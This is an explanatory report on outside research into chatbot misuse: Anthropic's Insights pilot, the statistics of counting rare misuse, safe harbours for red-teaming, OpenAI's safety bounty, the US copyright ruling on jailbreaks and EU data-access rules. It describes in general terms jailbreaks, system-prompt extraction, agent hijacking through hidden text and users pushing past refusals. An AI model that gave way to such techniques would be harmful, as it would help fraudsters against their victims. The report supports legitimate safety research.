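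| Team | Question | Main results | Clusters Anthropic altered or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT Lab, Stanford | What work do people bring to AI, what part do they keep for themselves, and where does the collaboration break down? | People led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations; 49.7% contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding | 1.9%, covering 4.28% of conversations |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | How do people feel while using Claude, and how does that relate to its behaviour? | Users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed | 3.33%, covering 3.85% of conversations |
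| METR | How much time do coding agents save, and how does this change from one model to the next? | Newer models seem to save more time than older ones | 1.8%, covering 2.96% of conversations |

Only the Stanford team had finished its paper when Anthropic announced the results in August, so the other two sets of findings are preliminary. Oxford's team found that mental states such as absorption and frustration form much the same patterns in Claude conversations as in everyday web browsing.

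*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results. The researchers sorted tasks by how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo. Of the conversations they could classify, 44% involved consequential tasks, such as a delicate email to a client, and another 12% involved high-stakes tasks, such as a contract with legal liability. People also put more effort into high-stakes tasks, with conversations averaging 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones.

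Shao and colleagues found that 56% of Claude conversations with a classifiable task involved consequential tasks. Anthropic summarized this as over half of Claude conversations, leaving out the 34% of conversations that contained no classifiable task. Including them lowers the share to about 37%. This small slip is easy to spot because Shao and colleagues published the full breakdown. A similar slip in a company's own threat report would be much harder to find.

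METR already had some experience with this kind of research. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treated as a soft upper bound on the real benefit. The pilot covered far more users, but METR could no longer read what they had written.

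### Misuse in the pilot's data

Misuse appeared in the three teams' results although none of them was studying it, for example as a cluster of people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic says it shared most of these clusters, and altered or removed only those that described how users had got round its safeguards rather than what the users were trying to do. It told the teams which clusters it had altered or removed, and why.

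Shao and colleagues describe the same step differently, writing that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they "did not comply with their usage policies". If that is right, most of the misuse Anthropic had recognised was gone before the Stanford team started, and the data would be useless for studying that misuse. Anthropic's version is more likely to be accurate, because its staff removed the conversations and it gives exact figures. The Stanford results also contain signs of bad behaviour, including a cluster of users who used urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority to push past Claude's refusals.

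Shao and colleagues came closest to counting misuse in their work on friction, where they attributed 0.6% of the conversations with friction, or roughly 750, to "adversarial user intent". This figure can't serve as an estimate of misuse because it counts only conversations in which a user's bad intentions caused a problem. A fraudster whom Claude helped without hesitation would have had no friction and so would not be counted.

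Anthropic has released the exact outputs that the teams received. They are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. Before the release, a group at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the outputs and failed. A criminologist can now look through the clusters to learn what kinds of prohibited help people ask Claude for, which might suggest scams nobody has studied yet or better prompts for a model test. To use Insights to answer a new question, though, the criminologist would have to fill in Anthropic's form for interested researchers and hope for an invitation. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided how far it can expand it.

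### Counting rare misuse without reading transcripts

Insights works best for common activities. When the tool was new, the software developer Simon Willison listed the most frequent uses of Claude it had found, starting with web and mobile app development at 10.4% of conversations. If Claude wrongly added one conversation in a thousand to that category, the figure would hardly change. With the same error rate for a rare activity, the wrongly added conversations can outnumber the real ones.

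Suppose a fraud researcher wants to know how many people ask Claude for help with romance scams. In a sample of 1,000,000 conversations, 500 are requests for such help. Claude classifies the conversations, catching 80% of these requests and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other conversations.

- Real cases flagged: 500 × 0.80 = 400
- Innocent conversations flagged: 999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total flags: about 1,400

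Only 29% of the flags are correct, and the total number of flags is nearly three times the true number of cases. The classifier also misses 100 real cases.

Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the expected number of false flags from the total number of flags, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. With the correct rates, this gives (1,400 − 1,000) ÷ 0.799, or about 500, which is the true number of cases. But the researcher has to know the false-flag rate very precisely. If she believes it is 0.05%, she will estimate about 1,100 cases from the same 1,400 flags, and if she believes it is 0.14%, she will estimate none.

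A researcher who could read transcripts could check a random sample of, say, 200 flagged conversations. She would find about 57 real cases, and could then estimate that the 1,400 flags contained between 310 and 490. She would still have trouble finding the 100 missed cases, which are scattered among nearly a million other conversations. Someone who sees only the output of Insights can't even check the flags, because she gets only a number and a description that Claude wrote.

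The description may make things worse. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to name a cluster after its most worrying members, partly because the naming instructions slightly favour labels that clearly describe harm. Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". In the example, all 1,400 conversations could easily end up under a heading about romance scams, even though a thousand of them came from people who were simply lonely. If the question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor.

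Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use these clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is. It recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring frequency and open questions for finding out what a category contains. The multiple-choice questions should always include an option such as "nothing notable". The advice is sensible but doesn't solve the researcher's problem, because the classifier in the example was already answering a yes-or-no question.

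In the pilot, the teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten random conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. At first the labels agreed 56% of the time. The team rewrote the questions until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten conversations.

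This method helps find badly worded questions, but it is weak evidence that the final ones are accurate. Even a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a one in eighteen chance of getting all ten conversations right. The team had also adjusted its questions to fit those particular conversations, so a perfect score on them isn't an independent test. Ten conversations are also too few to test for rare misuse, because at the rate in the example, a sample of ten has only about a 0.5% chance of containing even one real case.

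Shao and colleagues then applied the questions to 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the available categories. On their scale, zero means every conversation got the same label and one means all labels were equally common. Most questions scored well, including the one about how serious a task was, which scored 0.75. However, a high score shows only that the labels vary, and a classifier that assigned them at random would score close to one. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels on the Claude conversations and expect some to be wrong.

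METR had better data for checking Claude's estimates, because an earlier study of software developers had recorded how long tasks took. Claude's estimates correlated with those times, which is encouraging, but estimates can correlate perfectly with the true times and still all be twice too high. No such record exists for fraud, because nobody has a list of which Claude users are scammers.

WildChat conversations also differ from those on Claude. WildChat users lean towards casual and creative conversation, and some questions that had worked well on that dataset produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because its staff strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this problem when using Insights by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams could not do this because each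 new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

Anthropic's often-quoted accuracy figure doesn't settle the matter either. When the company hand-checked the tool for its original paper on Clio, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. The check covered only the topics of conversations, and Anthropic says nobody should cite the figure for judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. Judging whether a user is lying to a woman he met online is surely at least as hard. In a sample of a million conversations, a 3% error rate would misplace 30,000, sixty times the number of real scams in the example.

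A fraud researcher could better estimate the false-flag rate by running her question on all of WildChat, where she can read whatever the classifier flags. With about a million conversations and a rate near 0.1%, she would have around a thousand false flags, far more than a pilot team's sample of ten could provide. The rate on Claude might differ, so she would need someone at Anthropic to read a random sample of the flagged Claude conversations and tell her how many were flagged correctly. She could mix in some conversations she wrote herself, half of them scams, to see how often the company's reader judged those correctly.

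## Legal protection for researchers who test without permission

A company that invites outside researchers can also exclude people, including its critics. Supporters of legal protection would argue that researchers need it more than they need the company's permission. A misuse researcher can usually buy the same account as a fraudster, which gives her the access she needs for many questions, but she has no assurance that the company won't close her account or sue her when it sees what she typed.

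The precedent is computer security, where outsiders have long looked for flaws in other people's software. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for research on AI safety.

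Rules against misuse tend to deter honest people more than criminals, because a fraudster who loses an account can open another, while an academic may lose a tool she needs for the rest of her work. If only the honest testers stop, the flaws remain for criminals to find.

### Terms that forbid the test

Because misuse researchers have to imitate criminals, terms of service that ban a fraudster's request for a scam script also ban a criminologist's.

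Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere dealt with researchers who test without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, but these mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as ways of breaking into accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the tester reported the results, but made no legal promise. The team found an appeals process for suspended users only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

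Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who later co-wrote the proposal, without warning or explanation while he was testing whether its image generator copied other people's work. The team says such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees.

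The evidence on deterrence is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the team and their colleagues, some of whom described choosing safer subjects, such as text instead of images, to stay out of trouble. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone who avoided the field altogether for fear of the consequences, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But people who have lost an account are also more likely to join a campaign about it, which would make the problem look larger.

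All of this describes the companies in early 2024. OpenAI saw an early draft of the paper and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" before the paper came out.

### Two safe harbours

The team proposes that companies make two voluntary promises. More than 350 people signed an open letter asking companies to do so, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the team's announcement of the letter.

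Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten to sue anyone doing good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the tests as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under copyright law for getting round its safeguards, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The company's judgment of what counts as good faith would not be final, since a researcher could defend her conduct in court. The promise would cover only civil claims, so a researcher could still be prosecuted, which matters most for tests that might produce abuse imagery.

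The technical safe harbour covers researchers' accounts. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers, would not restrict a study because it threatened the company's interests, and would reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. This commitment is weaker than the flat promise not to sue, but some weakness is probably unavoidable because a company's software may flag an account before a person has reviewed it.

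Longpre and colleagues want bodies independent of the company to help decide who qualifies, and they suggest two ways. In the first, universities, charities or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, would approve people in advance. Each body would get its own API keys (codes that identify a customer's software) and would be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

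The second way relies on registration and appeals:

1. Before starting, the researcher registers her name, API key, institution and timetable, and lists the topics on which she expects to break the usage policy.
2. If the company's systems flag her account, staff look for a registration. If they find none, they can suspend her.
3. If they find one, they check that the institution is a recognised one, that the prompts fit the stated topics and dates, and that she has followed the disclosure rules.
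4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and explain why to her institution or supervisor.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

This would help the criminologist whose harmful prompts put her over Anthropic's enforcement threshold. Half her prompts would still break the rules, but staff could see that she had disclosed this in advance.

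Advance approval is still permission, even if it comes from a university instead of a company. A university that is held responsible for every misuse of its keys might also approve very few studies of fraud. Registration is better in this respect because nobody has to approve the work before it begins, but it favours people at recognised institutions. Longpre and colleagues say that legal protection should depend on how a researcher behaves rather than who she is, yet the third step takes her employer into account. Southen, who worked as an independent artist, might well have failed it.

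More recent advocates seem to accept such conditions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for "targeted" safe harbours that protect good-faith research and auditing only if auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", presumably a case where a protected test harms someone and nobody has to pay.

### What companies promise now

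In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* said that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The people who wrote the brief also worked on the 2024 proposal, and it relies on the same review of seven companies, so it adds little independent evidence.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs schemes for reporting software flaws, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the nearest thing to a standard promise of legal protection. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues them. This covers most of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. It protects researchers' accounts less, because an exemption from the terms removes one reason for a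 suspension but does not give researchers a way to appeal one.

The promise also covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a shop builds its customer-service chatbot on another company's model, the shop can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that the model's developer won't. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but does not name any organisation that had adopted the new terms, so it is evidence that a good template exists, but not that researchers are protected by it.

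A bug bounty pays for reports of flaws that the company wants to hear about. OpenAI (2026) launched one for safety and abuse in March. For example, it pays for attacks that hijack an AI agent with hidden text at least half the time, and for ways to evade account bans. But the public programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI takes them only in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers must apply to join.

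OpenAI would probably not pay a criminologist who got ChatGPT to write a convincing romance scam. It excludes general breaches of its content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", and she could demonstrate the impact only by deceiving someone. She might still persuade OpenAI to make an exception, which it considers for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. However, there is no obvious specific fix for a chatbot's ability to write affectionate messages.

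Coordinated flaw disclosure is a different arrangement, though the two often go together. The finder privately reports a flaw to every developer it affects, gives them time to fix it, and can then publish. Nobody has to pay the finder. "Flaw" is deliberately broader than computer security's term "vulnerability", and can include a model complying with requests to help with fraud. Longpre and colleagues quote the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for this kind of research, as saying that computer security's norms of giving developers time to fix flaws and not retaliating against finders should eventually extend to AI.

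The difference between bounty programmes and coordinated disclosure matters most for publication. In a bounty programme, the company's terms may restrict publication even after a fix, as Anthropic's do for biological jailbreaks. Coordinated disclosure delays publication but doesn't let the company block it. Because findings have to be public to be usable, coordinated disclosure suits misuse research much better than a bounty, even though it pays less.

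### The US copyright ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A chatbot's software is probably copyrighted in part, so researchers worried that a jailbreak might count as bypassing such a lock. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner requested another exemption for research on bias in generative models. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council then sought to widen the proposed exemption to AI "trustworthiness" research, a category broad enough to include tests for fraud and malware.

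The Librarian refused, on the advice given in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The Office thought the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was not what stood in its way. It went through three techniques that researchers use:

- **Opening a new account after a ban.** The researcher logs in with a valid password, so she hasn't bypassed the lock, even if she has broken the company's terms.
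- **Coping with limits on how fast users can send requests.** Software that waits before trying again is obeying the limit.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** A guardrail does not demand a key, since an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts gets past it, and the model appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other.

NTIA agreed about the first two but not entirely about the third. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt (the hidden instructions that guide its answers) would be circumvention, and it supported an exemption. The disagreement hardly affects fraud research, which rarely needs the system prompt.

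Supporters of the exemption still saw some benefit in the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that a researcher whom a company threatens under section 1201 can now cite the Office's reasoning. This helps less than an exemption would, because a court could still disagree. The ruling also does not affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the Justice Department's policy on that law protects *security* research, which may not include asking a chatbot for scam scripts.

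The Office's reading of the evidence weakens the case for legal protection more than the refusal itself does. It asked for examples of research that section 1201 had stopped and found none, though it did find research that account suspensions had hampered. One team testing jailbreaks on several chatbots had to limit its work on Ernie, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, because repeated attempts got its accounts suspended. The team reported no trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots. After Midjourney banned Southen, he opened two more accounts and finished his project, though he lost those accounts too. The Office also quoted Longpre and colleagues' own warning that legal safe harbours do not prevent suspensions.

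Fear of a lawsuit may still deter people from starting a study, and these cases would be hard to detect. But on this evidence, the technical safe harbour would help misuse research more than the legal one. It is also harder to obtain, because the US government can decline to prosecute researchers but has no comparable policy to keep their accounts open.

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that a Copyright Office official said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, and that Congress or other agencies might want to act. The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence and opponents until February. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing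 exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider, so security researchers should keep their exemption until 2030.

### A fraudster who claims to be a researcher

Suppose OpenAI suspends a man who has spent two weeks asking ChatGPT for romance-scam scripts, and he replies that he is studying fraud. If he has sent the scripts to victims, the proposal clearly would not protect him, because it covers only researchers who obey the law and avoid harming others. A promise from OpenAI also would not bind the police or his victims. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* similarly states that research conducted for extortion is not in good faith, which would exclude someone who found a jailbreak and demanded money to keep quiet about it.

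He is much harder to deal with if OpenAI catches him before he has contacted anyone, because his prompts may be identical to a criminologist's. The duty to report flaws promptly doesn't help tell them apart, since an honest tester might have nothing to report after two weeks. HackerOne advises asking about borderline conduct beforehand and, in a dispute over good faith, looking to common practice in security research, but that field has no common practice for impersonating a widowed engineer.

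Registration settles most of these cases. The man did not register, so OpenAI can keep his account closed without proving what he intended. An honest researcher who forgot to register would lose her account too, but that seems fair if she keeps her protection against a lawsuit, which depends on her conduct and not on whether she registered. Companies would still have to deal with the number of claims. OpenAI bans whole networks of scammers, and if every member claimed to be a researcher, independent reviewers would have little time for the real ones. Reviewers would need to be able to reject unregistered claims quickly.

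Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour of this kind would not enable more malicious use. This is persuasive for the promise not to sue, because the threat of a lawsuit from OpenAI deters few fraudsters. It is less certain for the protection against account suspension, since a fraudster with a university post could register a plausible study in advance.

### A method published before the fix

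Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that reliably makes a chatbot write scam scripts, and posts it online ten days after telling the company. She would lose both kinds of protection, because the proposal requires her to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she waited until day 91, she would keep both protections even if the company had done nothing, so the deadline gives the company a reason to act.

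The 90-day rule comes from software, where a programmer can often correct the faulty code and send out an update. A jailbreak may have no equivalent repair. The company can block the published wording, but nearly endless variations may still get through. Developers also change their models often, so after 90 days the finding may describe a version that nobody uses. Some flaws affect several companies at once, and one developer's agreement to publication would not protect the others' users. Researchers have tried the same adversarial prompts on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, for example.

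For everyday fraud, the researcher can avoid much of the conflict by publishing her result before her method. She could immediately report that a chatbot wrote usable scam material in, for example, 40 of 100 attempts, and hold back her prompts. The public can learn something important from Mai and colleagues' success rates, which don't give a fraudster a script. Researchers whose work the Copyright Office examined did something similar by shortening harmful answers or printing only a few examples. Other researchers need the prompts to check the result, but she could share them privately until the deadline.

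If a company hasn't fixed a flaw after 90 days, there is a strong case for letting the researcher publish a method that produces scam scripts. A fixed deadline is harder to defend when the method would help someone make a biological weapon, because publishing it without a fix could do far more harm than withholding it. Longpre and colleagues allow for separate criteria for the most dangerous exploits, which seems right, though whoever sets those criteria will have some power to suppress embarrassing results.

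### Protection without records

Even a perfect safe harbour would only help researchers test the model. It would stop a company from punishing them for how they use its product, but it wouldn't oblige the company to share any of its records.

The proposal's rules exclude usage and enforcement records. Researchers must not deliberately access other people's data, and if a flaw accidentally exposes someone's conversations, they must stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy. Users deserve that protection, but it means outsiders can get these records only if a company volunteers them or a law requires it to share them.

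## A legal right to access under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to some of the data held by very large online services. The Act regulates online intermediaries, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each of these as a very large online platform (VLOP) or a very large online search engine (VLOSE). It designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

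The case for a legal right draws on what happened when access was voluntary. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) says that before the DSA, researchers depended on goodwill or personal relationships to get data from social media companies. Companies have since withdrawn much of what they used to offer. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives the examples of X, which now charges high fees for its API, and Meta, which shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. AI companies could do the same. Anthropic, for example, chose three teams for its Insights pilot and has no obligation to invite more.

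Under Article 40, a public authority decides who may see non-public data and on what terms, whereas Anthropic set the terms in its pilot. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. A company's commercial interests can justify changing how it provides the data, such as by adding security measures, but not an automatic refusal. The company also can't add its own conditions on how researchers handle personal data.

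Platform companies objected that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, pointed out in a September 2026 keynote that the same companies regularly sell such data. Those sales make the companies look inconsistent, but they don't show that researchers would be careful. The objection is also stronger for chatbots than for social networks, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post.

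### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company and do not have to work for a university. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include broad harms such as the spread of illegal content. The company must give access without undue delay, and in real time if technically possible.

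A fraud researcher could use Article 40(12) to collect the posts that a scam network published on X. She would learn little about ChatGPT this way, because hardly any of what people type there is public. The company also still controls access in practice. Seiling and colleagues found that in the first year researchers encountered inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

Article 40(4) covers non-public data. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator that supervises the DSA, and the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision on access. For most designated services, including ChatGPT, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves an application, the applicant becomes a "vetted researcher" for that project only, and the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. Under Irish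 law, set out in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the company must then provide access.

The delegated act lists examples of data that researchers might request, including histories of what individual users saw and did, and archives of the content and accounts that a company has moderated. These are close to the usage and enforcement records that misuse researchers lack. The list does not mention chatbot conversations, but it is not exhaustive. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers for applicants, confirms that researchers may request any type of data if they meet the conditions. However, Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies tend to read the word "data" more narrowly.

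### Whether the law covers ordinary chats

The DSA has no category for AI chatbots. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* classifies ChatGPT as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that can search the web to answer prompts. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

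The Commission gave OpenAI four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties. The company must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, pay for independent audits, publish a record of the adverts it carries and give researchers data. OpenAI must repeat the risk assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

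If Article 40 covers only ChatGPT's search function, fraud researchers will still lack access to most of the conversations that interest them, because a fraudster can ask ChatGPT for a love letter from a "widowed engineer" without using web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, regard the status of ordinary chats as unsettled. They note that the 159.1 million search users are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU.

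They offer two reasons why the law may cover those chats. The Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions when it designated the service. The DSA also requires companies to assess the risks of "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission's announcement refers to its power to investigate "any related system". But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which is a precedent for a narrower reading.

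The comparison with Snapchat seems weak. Snapchat's messages pass between two people, while ChatGPT's pass between a person and the company's own model. A single ChatGPT conversation can also include answers with and without a web search, and it would be hard to say which parts the law covered. Still, OpenAI has an obvious interest in the narrower reading, and the question will stay open until the Commission or a court decides it.

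Even the wider reading would leave out a lot of AI use. The Commission designated ChatGPT, so a gang that sends its requests through OpenAI's API is probably not using the designated service. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA, as Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. The Commission had added no other services to its list by 18 October, when Peers (2026) updated *Digital Services Act*, a running summary of the law. A researcher therefore has no right under Article 40 to Anthropic's records of how people use Claude.

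### An application about romance scams

Suppose a criminologist at a German university wants to know how often people use ChatGPT for romance scams against victims in the EU, and how many of the accounts used for these scams OpenAI catches. Once OpenAI's duties have begun, she applies through the Commission's online portal. Each application can cover only one service, so if she suspects that the scammers find their victims on Facebook, she must apply separately for Facebook's data.

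**Eligibility.** She has to prove that she works for a research organisation, which can include a charity that does scientific research in the public interest. She must also disclose who funds the project and promise to publish the results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán requires her to be independent of commercial interests, and disclosing such an interest does not satisfy that requirement. A stipend from OpenAI's fellowship could therefore count against her, though it is less clear whether $1,000 of API credits would.

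The project must help people understand a systemic risk in the EU or judge what the company is doing about it. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the recognised risks but do not name fraud. Fraud fits awkwardly under "illegal content", because the risk there lies in dissemination, and a scam script in a private chat has not yet been disseminated. It fits better under consumer protection. The law also covers risks that arise from how people use a service, which describes misuse well. According to Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*, Slovenia's regulator counts online fraud among the risks that vetted researchers may study, though the Irish regulator does not have to agree.

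**Necessity.** She must describe the data she wants, the period it covers and why less data would not be enough. If she could get similar data elsewhere, she must explain why it is inadequate. This is easy to explain because public collections contain few chats from scammers.

The amount of data is harder to justify. She could make a modest request for OpenAI's files on accounts it banned for romance scams, but she couldn't use them to learn about the accounts it missed. To estimate those, she needs a sample of ordinary conversations. If 500 in every million involve romance scams, a sample of 10,000 would contain about five, too few for a useful estimate. A sample of a million would contain enough, but it would also include about 999,500 other private conversations. Studying rarer misuse requires collecting more innocent people's conversations, which makes the request harder to justify as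 proportionate.

She could reduce the intrusion by asking OpenAI to run a classifier over the million conversations and give her only the flagged ones. With the error rates assumed earlier for Anthropic Insights, she would read about 1,400 conversations, 400 of them real cases.

**Security.** Her plan must identify the risks to users' privacy and to the company's confidential information, and explain how she would limit them. If she wants personal data, she must state her legal basis under EU data protection law and show that she has assessed the risks to the people concerned. The regulator may insist on a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where she can analyse the data but not take a copy away. OpenAI or a third party could run it. The operator must log who looked at what and provide enough computing power for the project.

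The criminologist can apply directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, or to Germany's coordinator, which would give an opinion and forward the application to Ireland. The Irish regulator decides in either case. If it agrees, it sends OpenAI a reasoned request specifying what to provide, how, and between which dates, and publishes a summary on the portal.

**OpenAI's objections.** OpenAI can ask the regulator to amend the request on two grounds, one of which is that it does not have the data. This could be a problem for the classifier plan, because the set of flagged conversations would not exist until somebody ran the classifier. The criminologist could avoid the problem by running it herself in a secure environment, but she would then have access to all one million conversations.

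The other ground is that access would create a significant weakness in the service's security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. OpenAI might argue that its files on banned accounts reveal how it detects scammers. The regulator would have to consider how likely and serious the harm was, and whether the safeguards in the request already dealt with it. A secure environment would address much of this objection, although the criminologist's published paper could still reveal confidential information.

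If the regulator rejects OpenAI's objections, OpenAI can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if the talks fail.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, which it can extend if it gives reasons |
| OpenAI asks for an amendment | 15 days after it receives the reasoned request |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days after the regulator rules on the amendment |
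| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days after OpenAI asks |
| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days after it begins |

The limits in working days add up to 145, or nearly seven months, not counting the 15 days for an amendment request and the time the regulator takes to rule on it. If the criminologist applied in early February 2027, she could expect a decision around the end of May. A fully contested request could last into the autumn even if nobody went to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish law firm Matheson, says that a company may have to appeal as soon as it gets the reasoned request if it thinks the researcher is entitled to no data at all.

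Once the researcher has access, OpenAI must give her the documents she needs to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. It may not stop her from using standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request includes that restriction. The regulator can end her access if she no longer meets the conditions.

Coimisiún na Meán also forbids vetted researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside the approved team, including journal peer reviewers. They may not use the data for a second project, and a colleague who joins later must apply separately. These rules protect ChatGPT's users but make the findings hard to check. To repeat the work, another team would have to go through the whole process again, and by then OpenAI might have deleted some of the conversations.

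### Applications and refusals so far

The delegated act came into force on 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*.

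In mid-September, Weller told an audience in Hamburg that coordinators had still approved none of the applications for non-public data. Eighty working days had passed since the May count, so any of the 49 applications that coordinators had not refused and researchers had not withdrawn must have been late or on an extension. Weller said coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval.

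At the end of October, Slovenia's regulator was still inviting researchers to an introductory event in December, and planned to write national guidelines in 2027. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is permanent and how much comes from everyone still learning a new procedure. Most applications go to one regulator in Ireland, and that will not change as people gain experience. Seiling and colleagues predicted this bottleneck in 2025 and called on governments to fund the coordinators properly.

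Goanta and Iamnitchi have published the most informative account of a refusal. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's presidential election in 2024. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and Coimisiún na Meán refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of the seven conditions:

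- proof that the applicants were eligible researchers
- independence from commercial interests
- security and confidentiality
- the need for the data and for the period requested
- what the team would publish, given the need to protect personal data

Some of these failures were about paperwork. All the applicants worked full time at universities, but they had sent documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept and had applied before it published its guidance. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They argue that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure run by their university, with its lawyers and security staff involved from the start, rather than something like a grant proposal.

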